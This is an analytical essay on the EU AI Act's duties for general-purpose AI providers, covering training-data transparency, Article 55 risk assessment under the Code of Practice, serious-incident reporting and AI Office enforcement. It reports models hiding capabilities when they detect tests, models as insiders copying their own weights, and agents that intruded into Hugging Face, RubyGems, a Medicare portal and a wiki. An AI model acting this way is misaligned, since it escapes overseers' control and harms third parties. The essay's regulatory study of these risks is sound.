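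*Like Company v Google*, a case brought by a Hungarian publisher and now before the Court of Justice, shows why that matters. It is the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the Court, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026). *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court that the questions about training are hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, since nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The Opinion does not bind the Court. The case began before providers had to publish summaries, but Google's current summary would not have helped the publisher, because it names no domains. The Opinion does accept that the Gemini chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer questions, a kind of use that the template's mandatory fields leave out.

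Szpunar nevertheless considers that training involves copying protected works, and his analysis favours applying the text and data mining exception to it. If the Court agrees, the opt-out will be the main way for rightsholders to keep their works out of training, and they will need to know whether providers respect it.

Under Recital 108 and the Commission's notice, the AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, and can demand corrections or impose a fine, but it does not carry out a "work-by-work assessment". The courts decide whether the provider copied a given book lawfully. The European Commission refers rightsholders to mediation and to Article 8 of the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, under which courts can order disclosure, but only after a rightsholder has started infringement proceedings. The Office's small staff could not realistically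 trace individual works through trillions of tokens, but under this arrangement nobody does so unless a rightsholder already has enough evidence to support a claim.

Providers argue that more detail would expose trade secrets. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) replies that well-funded laboratories should be able to manage what small open-source developers have done. That addresses the workload but not secrecy, since several of the small developers relied on public or licensed data and had less to hide. The secrecy argument is convincing for the proportions of a company's data mix and for its filtering methods, which competitors could copy, but the template already protects both. The argument is much weaker for the domain list, because the Commission weighed trade secrets when it designed the template and still required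 the domain names.

The Commission defends the template as a "common minimal baseline" and describes its limits as the result of careful balancing. Providers can currently choose whether to answer requests about the use of a particular domain. A fair compromise would be to make them answer anyone who can prove that they control the domain. A newspaper, for example, could then find out whether its site was used, while competitors would learn almost nothing about the overall mix of training data. This would require a change to the rules, but getting providers to publish the domain lists would not. The AI Office can see that those lists are missing by opening the summaries.

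## How systemic risks must be assessed and reduced

Article 55 requires providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Its current wording, in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, is brief. Evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and cybersecurity must be at an "adequate level".

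Article 55 sets out the first three duties in fewer than a hundred words. It does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or which attackers the provider must be able to keep out. It does not mention outside evaluators, and nobody has to approve a model before release. Under *Recital 114*, the duties are the same whether a provider offers the model on its own or inside a product, so a company cannot avoid them by selling only a chatbot.

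In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act turns uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category rather than resolving it. The category can cover new dangers, but a provider cannot tell from Article 55 alone whether it has done enough. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security, which Zacherl reproduces in full.

### The safety framework

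A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a description of how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. The Framework must set out:

- the points in a model's development that trigger a quick round of tests, such as a certain amount of training compute
- the company's risk tiers, and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable
- the safeguards it would need at each tier
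- when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed
- who is responsible for what.

The company must review the Framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests that its safeguards are inadequate. The review must cover any cases in which the company did not follow the Framework and explain why.

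### Four named risks, and others

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
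- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. But these count only if they meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider could exclude discrimination on the grounds that weaker models discriminate too, but it cannot exclude any of the four named risks in this way.

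### Testing the model

For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of numbers or just a word such as "moderate".

For cyber offence, one scenario might be a criminal group with little expertise using the model to break into hospital networks. The company would then test how many simulated networks the model can break into. Its testers must get at least as much capability out of the model as the criminals could, and must give it the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. The European Commission cites this among the provisions that extend the chapter to AI agents. Where appropriate, testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations.

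A model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that models have detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy, and argues that even full access to their weights and training logs does not solve the problem. The Code requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise such deception. It also requires a safety margin in case the tests understate the risk, but does not specify how large the margin must be.

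### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

The company's risk tiers are levels of danger, and are unrelated to the Act's upper tier of models. For each of the four named risks, the company must define tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The Code does not define any tiers itself. A company might write these for cyber offence:

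| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain known attacks | Refusing harmful requests |
| 2 | Help an amateur to attack a poorly defended network | Monitoring of users' requests |
| 3 | Break into well-defended networks by itself | Access for vetted users only, stronger protection of the weights |

Suppose tier 3 begins when a model can break into 10 of 20 well-defended test networks. A model that breaks into 8 is in tier 2, but with a safety margin of 3, the company would treat it as tier 3.

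A company may still release a model that reaches a high tier if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, taking its safeguards into account. If the risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also hold the model back, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it.

The Code lists possible safeguards, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what users ask and releasing the model in stages, but leaves the choice to the company. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises the Code for naming loss of control as a risk but giving little concrete guidance on preventing it and not mentioning emergency stops for agents.

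The security rules are more specific and require the company to decide which attackers it will defend against. These must include insiders and outside groups with resources comparable to those of ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. The company must plan for a better-funded foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack. It must also treat the model itself as a possible insider, because the model might try to copy its own weights out of the company. Listed measures include a register of all copies of the weights, encryption and isolated environments for running the model, but a company may replace them with others that achieve the same objectives.

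A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task, and the Code does not specify which capabilities to compare. Article 55 has no such exemption, so the company must still protect the model adequately.

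### The Model Report

In the Safety and Security Model Report, the company applies the Framework to a particular model. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, compare the model's risks with and without safeguards, and describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

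The company must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. These let an official see what the model did in a test that the company describes as passed. But five samples are too few to check a success rate. If a model produced dangerous instructions in 10% of its answers, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five samples contained any.

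The AI Office receives the Framework and the Model Report unredacted, except for any redactions to the Model Report that national security law requires. The public may see much less, because signatories must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

### From notification to release

A hypothetical company that has signed the Code learns on 1 February 2027 that a model it plans to train will exceed 10^25 FLOP. It uses all the time the rules allow and releases the model on 6 September.

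| Date | Step | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Deadline for notification | Notification, with the compute estimate |
| 15 March | Deadline for internal approval of the Framework | Nothing yet |
| 22 March | Deadline for sharing the Framework | Unredacted Framework |
| April to August | Training, internal and external evaluations | Nothing, unless it asks |
| 6 September | Release | Model Report, or an interim version |
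| 27 September | Latest date for a delayed report | Full Model Report |
| March 2028 | Six-monthly update, if the model is still among the company's most capable and has changed | Updated Model Report |

Nobody outside the company has to approve any of these documents. The company can release the model on 6 September even if no official has opened the Framework. Only the delay until 27 September depends on the AI Office, which must believe the company is acting in good faith.

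The Office therefore has the Framework for more than five months before release, and could object to a badly chosen risk tier during that time. But it may not see the company's reasons for releasing this model until the day of release. If the company submits an interim report, it must explain why the risks are acceptable but can leave out the evaluation results, which may arrive three weeks later. That could be too late for a model with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall all the copies.

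The rules are stricter if the company later makes a deliberate change that materially undermines its safety justification. It must then finish a new assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the change, but it has up to five business days after approving the updated report to send it to the Office.

### Independent external evaluation

Before release, signatories must have outside evaluators assess the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the signatory. They also need expertise in the risk they assess, so a specialist in cyberattacks would not normally be suitable for evaluating biological weapons risks. The signatory chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice in the Model Report.

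The first of two exceptions applies if the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable in a field with few specialists, but the Code does not specify what pay or contract terms the company must offer, and unattractive terms could leave it without applicants.

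The second exception covers a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one, which the Code calls the reference model. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and there must be no new risk scenario or other reason to think it more dangerous. The exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. But a model placed on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can be the reference without having had an outside evaluation, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Code also sets no explicit limit on using each new model as the reference for the next, so small increases could add up.

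After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here. The company cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and it cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

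Some companies also allow outside testing without a legal framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how they have given the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, access to particular models before release. The companies can withdraw this access at any time, and the Institute cannot demand changes to a model or stop its release.

The Code is firmer because it commits signatories to an outside evaluation for every systemic risk unless an exception applies. These evaluators cannot stop a release either, but the company must normally include their available reports in the Model Report, which goes to an authority with legal powers. The commitment lasts only while the company remains a signatory.

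### Does the provider set its own limits?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* objects that AI companies' voluntary safety commitments are circular: the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. The paper makes this charge against voluntary commitments outside the Act, but it can be adapted to the Code:

1. The provider sets its own risk tiers.
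2. It tests its own model.
3. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. Nobody has to approve the release.

The duty to control systemic risk would therefore bind a provider only as tightly as the provider chose.

The first premise is largely true. One company could require strong safeguards once a model can help an amateur attack a network, while another waits until a model can break into well-defended networks alone. Both tiers are measurable, so both companies could follow the Code and release equally dangerous models with very different protection. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that such discretion invites differing interpretations and makes enforcement harder. Companies must define a tier that the model has not yet reached, which makes them plan ahead, but when a model reaches the highest tier, the company can add another above it.

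The second premise leaves out the external evaluators, who make it harder for a provider to hide a bad result. However, the provider still chooses them and can sometimes do without them.

The third premise is accurate about the Code, but the conclusion does not follow, because the provider's judgement is not legally final. As Zacherl's edition shows, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office can therefore contest a provider's judgement that a risk is acceptable. It would have to show that the provider had breached a duty whose limits the Act does not define, and the provider knows the model far better than the Office does. The experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. The Commission has also sought outside technical help, including with evaluating agents.

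The fourth premise is true, although the Office can object to the Framework before release.

Defenders of the Code can also point to its minimum content. If the company in the example states in March that only vetted users will have access to tier 3 models, but releases one to everybody in September, the Office only needs to compare the company's conduct with its Framework, not decide how much risk is acceptable. However, a company that promises less is harder to catch, so this kind of enforcement rewards companies for limiting their commitments as well as for developing models cautiously.

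Another defence is that fixed limits would soon be out of date, as the compute threshold shows. That is a good reason to keep them out of the Act, but the Commission could set common risk tiers in guidance and revise them regularly. The chapter's lead drafters recommended reviewing the chapter at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

Common tiers would also have to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes the challenge as managing risk effectively without holding back innovation. The Code's lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would need the safety chapter, but warned that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching the Act's requirements for AI systems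 to the severity and uncertainty of each risk. For models, this could mean strict common tiers for biological weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic, and more discretion for manipulation, which is harder to measure.

The criticism is therefore right about the Code but overstated about the Act. Minimum tiers for the four named risks would reduce the problem without requiring the AI Office to approve every release.

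### Providers outside the Code

A provider that does not follow the Code, such as Meta, must show the Commission that it meets the duties in Article 55 by other adequate means. The Act does not list what such a provider must submit. A convincing submission would show how the provider tested the model, which systemic risks it found, why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and how it protects the model's weights. The provider could replace risk tiers with another method that works as well, such as a formal estimate of expected harm, but would have to defend the assumptions behind it.

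The largest difference is in timing. A non-signatory must notify the Commission that its model belongs in the upper tier, but Article 55 does not require it to send a Framework in advance or a Model Report by the day of release. If the company in the example had not signed, the AI Office might have only the notification on 6 September. The Commission expects non-signatories to report their measures, but if this company did not report them, the Office would have to start the enquiry itself. The Code closes this information gap in the Act only for companies that sign.

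### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard would give providers more legal certainty than the Code, because Article 55(2) reserves the presumption of compliance for standards. *Regulating AI Agents* incorrectly attributes the same presumption to the Code. *Recital 121* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives standards a key role in providing technical solutions in line with the state of the art.

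The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing AI standards in a joint committee whose members come largely from industry. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the delayed standards for high-risk systems are expected in the fourth quarter of 2026. Those standards will help the maker of a recruitment tool, for example, but they are not meant to specify how a model provider should test for biological or cyber risks. Legislators chose a code of practice for models because formal standardisation would have taken too long.

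This makes Article 55's reference to "standardised protocols" awkward. If the phrase meant only formal standards, the duty to evaluate models would have little content until those standards existed. It makes more sense to read it as including methods that specialists already share, but the article does not settle the point. Christoph Winter, general editor of a legal commentary on these rules, acknowledges in *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) that many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

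If the standard that eventually replaces the Code also let each provider choose its own risk tiers, the AI Office would find those choices harder to contest, because providers that followed the standard would be presumed to comply.

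## What counts as a serious incident and when it must be reported

Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 sets no limit in hours or days, unlike the EU's data protection law, which also requires companies to report data breaches "without undue delay" but adds a limit of 72 hours.

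Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes, defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
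- serious harm to property or the environment.

### A definition made for AI systems

The definition of a serious incident comes from the rules for high-risk systems such as the recruitment tool, whose makers must report these incidents to national regulators under Article 73. Legislators later reused it for general-purpose models, which it fits poorly in two ways.

The duty to report falls on the provider of a *model*, but a serious incident is defined as something that happens to a *system*. Read literally, Article 55 requires a model company to report incidents in products that other companies build on its model. Suppose a fault in an upper-tier model makes the recruitment tool reject women. The tool's maker would have to tell its national regulator once the high-risk rules apply, and the model company would have to tell the AI Office. But the model company may never hear about the fault,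 because Article 55 does not require the tool's maker to tell it.

Recital 115, in a copy published by Mishcon de Reya, avoids this problem by describing cases in which "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This wording suits model providers better and also mentions development, but a recital cannot replace the definition. The definition is easier to apply to AI agents, since a model that can act through other software is already an AI system. It is harder to apply to the theft of a model's weights. If someone copies them from the developer's servers, no AI system has malfunctioned and perhaps none of the four harms has occurred yet, although the thief can now run the model without its safeguards.

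The other problem is that providers only have to report harm that has already happened. They must guard against disasters that have never occurred, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm. But if an AI agent escapes from a test and enters a hospital's network, and an engineer disconnects it before it affects any patients, the provider may have nothing to report. The OECD, whose terminology the Commission tries to follow, would call this an AI hazard, not an AI incident.

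### How serious is serious?

The Commission's draft guidance explains the four harms in detail, but it covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes the reporting duty for models. Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, so the draft still helps show how the Commission might apply that definition to models. The Commission consulted the public on the draft from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

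The threshold is high for most of the harms. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be irreversible, for example because it destroys equipment that takes years to replace or essential records that nobody can restore. If an AI agent cut off a city's electricity for three days before engineers restored it, the power cut would not count under the infrastructure heading. It would be a serious incident only if it led to one of the other harms, such as a death in a hospital.

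The Commission would require reports of fundamental rights infringements only when they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This test works for a crashed delivery robot, but it is hard to apply to a database that an intruder has copied and left intact.

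Health is the exception, because serious harm to it can include a hospital stay, a temporary impairment of a bodily function, or a psychological illness that interferes with daily life. A chatbot that contributed to one user's severe breakdown could therefore cause a serious incident, even though an agent that broke into a hundred companies without lasting damage might not.

The draft also limits reporting to harm from a system's intended purpose or from misuse its provider could reasonably foresee. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so it is unclear how this limit would apply.

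### The Code's deadlines

The Code of Practice replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for the initial report. Each deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of the company | 5 days |
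| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A company must report an incident, such as a death or a disruption of infrastructure, if it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, even without proof. The deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days match those for high-risk systems in Article 73. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart there, and the Act's list of harms does not mention such breaches.

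It is therefore unclear whether a breach that causes none of the four harms is a serious incident. The five-day deadline would rarely matter if it applied only to breaches that also meet the Act's definition, as a strict reading could suggest. It would also make little sense to list the copying of weights, which seldom causes any of the four harms by itself. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, reports that the Commission's guidelines for model providers treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though the guidelines are not binding.

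The initial report must cover what happened and when, who suffered harm, which model was involved, what evidence there is, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. The company notes anything it doesn't yet know. A root cause analysis can follow, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

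For example, if a signatory learns on 1 March that its model has carried out a serious cyberattack, it must report this by 6 March. If it reports that day, an update is due on 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company itself initially judges when it has done this.

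An incident in Australia shows why it is sensible to allow an incomplete first report. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. According to Fischer and Presta, the company later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Under the Code, an unfinished investigation does not justify such a delay.

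Only signatories have committed to these deadlines. Other providers, such as Meta, only have to report "without undue delay", and the Commission would have to argue in each case that a delay was too long. Signatories must keep incident records for at least five years.

### Three incidents, one report

By September 2026, the public knew of at least three incidents in which OpenAI's agents had interfered with other people's websites or servers. The intrusion into Hugging Face and the uploads to RubyGems also raise the question of whether the Act covers models in testing. In the third incident, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office but not the wiki incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed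 to Euractiv that OpenAI had not sent a formal report on RubyGems either.

The table assumes that the Act applied to the models involved.

| | Hugging Face | RubyGems | German-language wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None known | None known | None known |
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None known | No, registration closed for only four days | No |
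| Infringement of fundamental rights obligations | Possible if agents exposed personal data on a large scale | Possible if stolen keys exposed such data | None apparent |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (Code only) | Yes | Probably, if the researchers are right | Only if agents bypassed access controls |
| Formal report by 18 September | Yes | No | No |

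The models compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, which is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense and so falls under the five-day deadline. The Act's own list of serious incidents is harder to satisfy. EU law counts some cloud services as critical infrastructure, and a platform that many companies rely on for their models might qualify, but the disruption would also have to be irreversible. Data protection offers a better argument, because EU law requires companies to keep personal data secure and data protection is a fundamental right. That argument applies only if the intrusion exposed personal data, and on the Commission's narrow reading a few names and email addresses would not be enough.

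**RubyGems.** The facts are disputed. The researchers who traced the agents to OpenAI found that they had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. If the researchers are right, an agent ran code on somebody else's servers and tried to steal access keys, which looks like a serious breach even if the theft failed. If OpenAI is right, its agents flooded a public service with unwanted packages that volunteers and staff had to clean up, which is probably not serious harm to property as the Commission defines it.

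The dates somewhat weaken OpenAI's position on RubyGems. The researchers published their findings on 11 September. Even if OpenAI had known nothing before then, a five-day deadline would have expired on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article. A 15-day deadline would have run until 26 September. Whether the report was late when the article appeared therefore depends on whether the incident was a cybersecurity breach, which OpenAI and the researchers disagree about.

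The German-language wiki is the clearest case of an incident below the threshold. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, goes through the definition and finds no death, no failure of critical infrastructure, no apparent infringement of fundamental rights and nothing close to serious harm to property. Hennis believed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident. Euractiv's reporting contradicts this, but the legal analysis does not depend on whether OpenAI reported it. The wiki's owner can delete the messages, and if anyone could edit the site, the agents did not break in.

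A missing report therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly. The Commission's spokesperson says the AI Office knows about RubyGems and is in contact with OpenAI. To establish a violation, the Commission would have to show that the incident led to one of the four harms, or persuade the Court of Justice that a cybersecurity breach is enough.

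Companies have a reason to prefer a narrow reading, since a report attracts the regulator's attention. The Code tries to reduce this concern by having signatories recognise, in recitals reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This makes it easier for a cautious company to report a doubtful case, but it doesn't protect the company if the report reveals a breach of another duty. As act legal observes, it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

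### Reportable by luck

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta, citing the same article, write that the definition "arguably wouldn't cover" the intrusion because it caused none of the four harms. On either reading, even the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents is a borderline case under the definition.

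Whether an incident counts as serious depends on the damage it causes, not the failure that started it. For example, the same model could escape from the same test on three occasions. On the first, it finds a server that holds the medical records of 100,000 Europeans and publishes them. On the second, it breaks into an equally well-defended server that contains only public software. On the third, the target's security team stops it at the last moment. The model's capabilities and the developer's mistake are the same each time, but only the first escape clearly meets the Act's definition. The second would count as a cybersecurity breach under the Code, and the third might not count at all.

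Limiting reports to harm that has already occurred is a poor rule for an early warning system, though it would be reasonable in a compensation law, where victims can claim only for actual harm. The AI Office needs to know when a developer's containment has failed, and it learns as much from the third escape as from the first. The Commission's draft guidance lists early warning as the first aim of reporting for high-risk systems, but its narrow reading of the harms works against that aim.

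American state laws have the same weakness. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. But all three states define the incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met their threshold. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold. The EU at least received a report, although it was uncertain whether the company was legally required to send it.

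### Should companies report near misses?

The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Hennis points out that signatories must already draw on near misses when identifying risks, and that a near miss can oblige them to reassess their Framework or update a Model Report. The Code also suggests that companies monitor software repositories and public forums for signs of how people use their models. RubyGems is a software repository, and a wiki full of agents' messages is much like a public forum, so such monitoring might have revealed both incidents early.

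But a near miss alone does not require an incident report. The AI Office may see data about near misses in the report on a related serious incident, or when a company updates its other documents. If a company has ten near misses and no serious incident, the Office may learn of them only months later, if at all.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends making near-miss reporting mandatory. It also recommends extending the reporting duty to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove doubt about whether the duty covers models in testing. The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, which GovAI takes as evidence of gaps in the existing reporting rules. GovAI also says the EU does not require an independent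 investigation after an incident or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. OpenAI voluntarily allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

Other EU laws already require companies to report near misses. Makers of medical devices must report incidents that might have led to a death, and companies under the EU's main cybersecurity directive must report incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption. The AI Act's legislators chose a narrower definition of a serious incident.

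The main objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. In its draft guidance, the Commission says the focus on serious incidents serves "an important filtering function", without which authorities could receive a flow of information that requires no action. The AI Office has little spare capacity to sort through that information. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

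The number of reports would depend on how "near miss" is defined. If ten providers each reported two near misses a week, and each report took an official a day, the work would fill 1,040 working days a year. That is about five full-time officials, which is a lot for a unit of 36 but not impossible. But if every successful attempt to get around a model's safeguards counted as a near miss, a single popular chatbot could produce thousands a day. The Code's definition does not exclude this, because it sets no minimum probability that the harm would have happened.

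The objection is also stronger for high-risk systems, which the guidance covers, than for models. Thousands of companies may eventually make high-risk systems, and their reports will go to regulators in 27 countries. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 providers in the upper tier. These companies have the staff to sort their own near misses, and the Code already lets them combine similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest.

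A narrower duty would answer most of the objection. Providers could report incidents individually only when a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, leaves a test environment or evades a control meant to stop it, and summarise everything else every few months. All three imaginary escapes would then require individual reports, but ordinary attempts to trick a chatbot would not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that existing proposals for reporting systems have different and even conflicting goals. Helping a regulator to punish companies conflicts with learning from incidents. Punishment requires a clear threshold and reliable evidence, while learning requires frequent and candid reports, and companies are unlikely to be candid if each report may lead to a fine. GovAI therefore proposes trials of safe harbour arrangements,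 which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and openly.

Adding near misses to Article 3(49) would require new legislation and would also affect the makers of high-risk systems unless legislators wrote a separate definition for models. The Commission could update the Code more quickly, but the change would bind only companies that sign it.

### OpenAI's own framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed further cases of what it calls misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. Euractiv explains misalignment as a model taking unexpected actions. That definition concerns the model's behaviour, whereas the Act starts from the harm that results. For example, an agent that turns a stranger's wiki into a message board has done something unexpected, whether or not it has damaged anything.

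OpenAI already had some such procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the company's formal response plans, which include protocols for AI safety incidents, thresholds for escalating them and staff on call. These plans cover what happens inside the company after someone raises the alarm. The new framework adds a commitment to report cases sooner. This is useful because, according to a Reuters report that Hennis cites, OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything in public.

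However, the framework cannot replace a legal duty. OpenAI wrote it and can change it, and a public account of a model's odd behaviour need not contain the evidence and root cause analysis that the Code requires in an incident report. The framework also applies only to OpenAI. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for a serious incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind and found no information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU had been affected.

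## What the AI Office can order, inspect and fine

Under Article 88, which the reference page *EU AI Act* reproduces, only the Commission can supervise and enforce Chapter V, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator that wants action against a model provider has to ask the Commission.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate in sequence, from information requests through evaluations to corrective measures, all backed by fines. Under the Act's articles, however, each power has its own legal condition, and the Commission can sometimes use a stronger power without first using a weaker one.

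| Power | Main condition | Who formally acts |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | Anything beyond the required documentation must be necessary to assess compliance | Commission |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or an upper-tier model may pose systemic risks | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board |
| Request access to a model and appoint experts (Article 92) | An evaluation | Commission |
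| Request corrective measures, up to a recall (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate, with an extra condition for risk mitigation | Commission |
| Make commitments binding (Article 93) | An upper-tier provider offers them during a structured dialogue | Commission |
| Impose fines (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the provider to reply | Commission |

A structured dialogue is an optional discussion that the AI Office can open with a provider before the Commission requests information, access or corrective measures.

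The division of tasks has little legal effect, because the Office is part of the Commission. But the Office's specialists prepare a case, while the Commission, whose members are politicians, is responsible for the fine or the recall. In practice, using the strongest powers therefore requires the political backing that Brando Benifei finds lacking.

### Requests for information

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

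In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogues are not sufficient. These informal talks are quicker and may produce franker answers. However, a vague answer in a dialogue does not breach a formal request, so the Commission must send one before it can fine the company for refusing.

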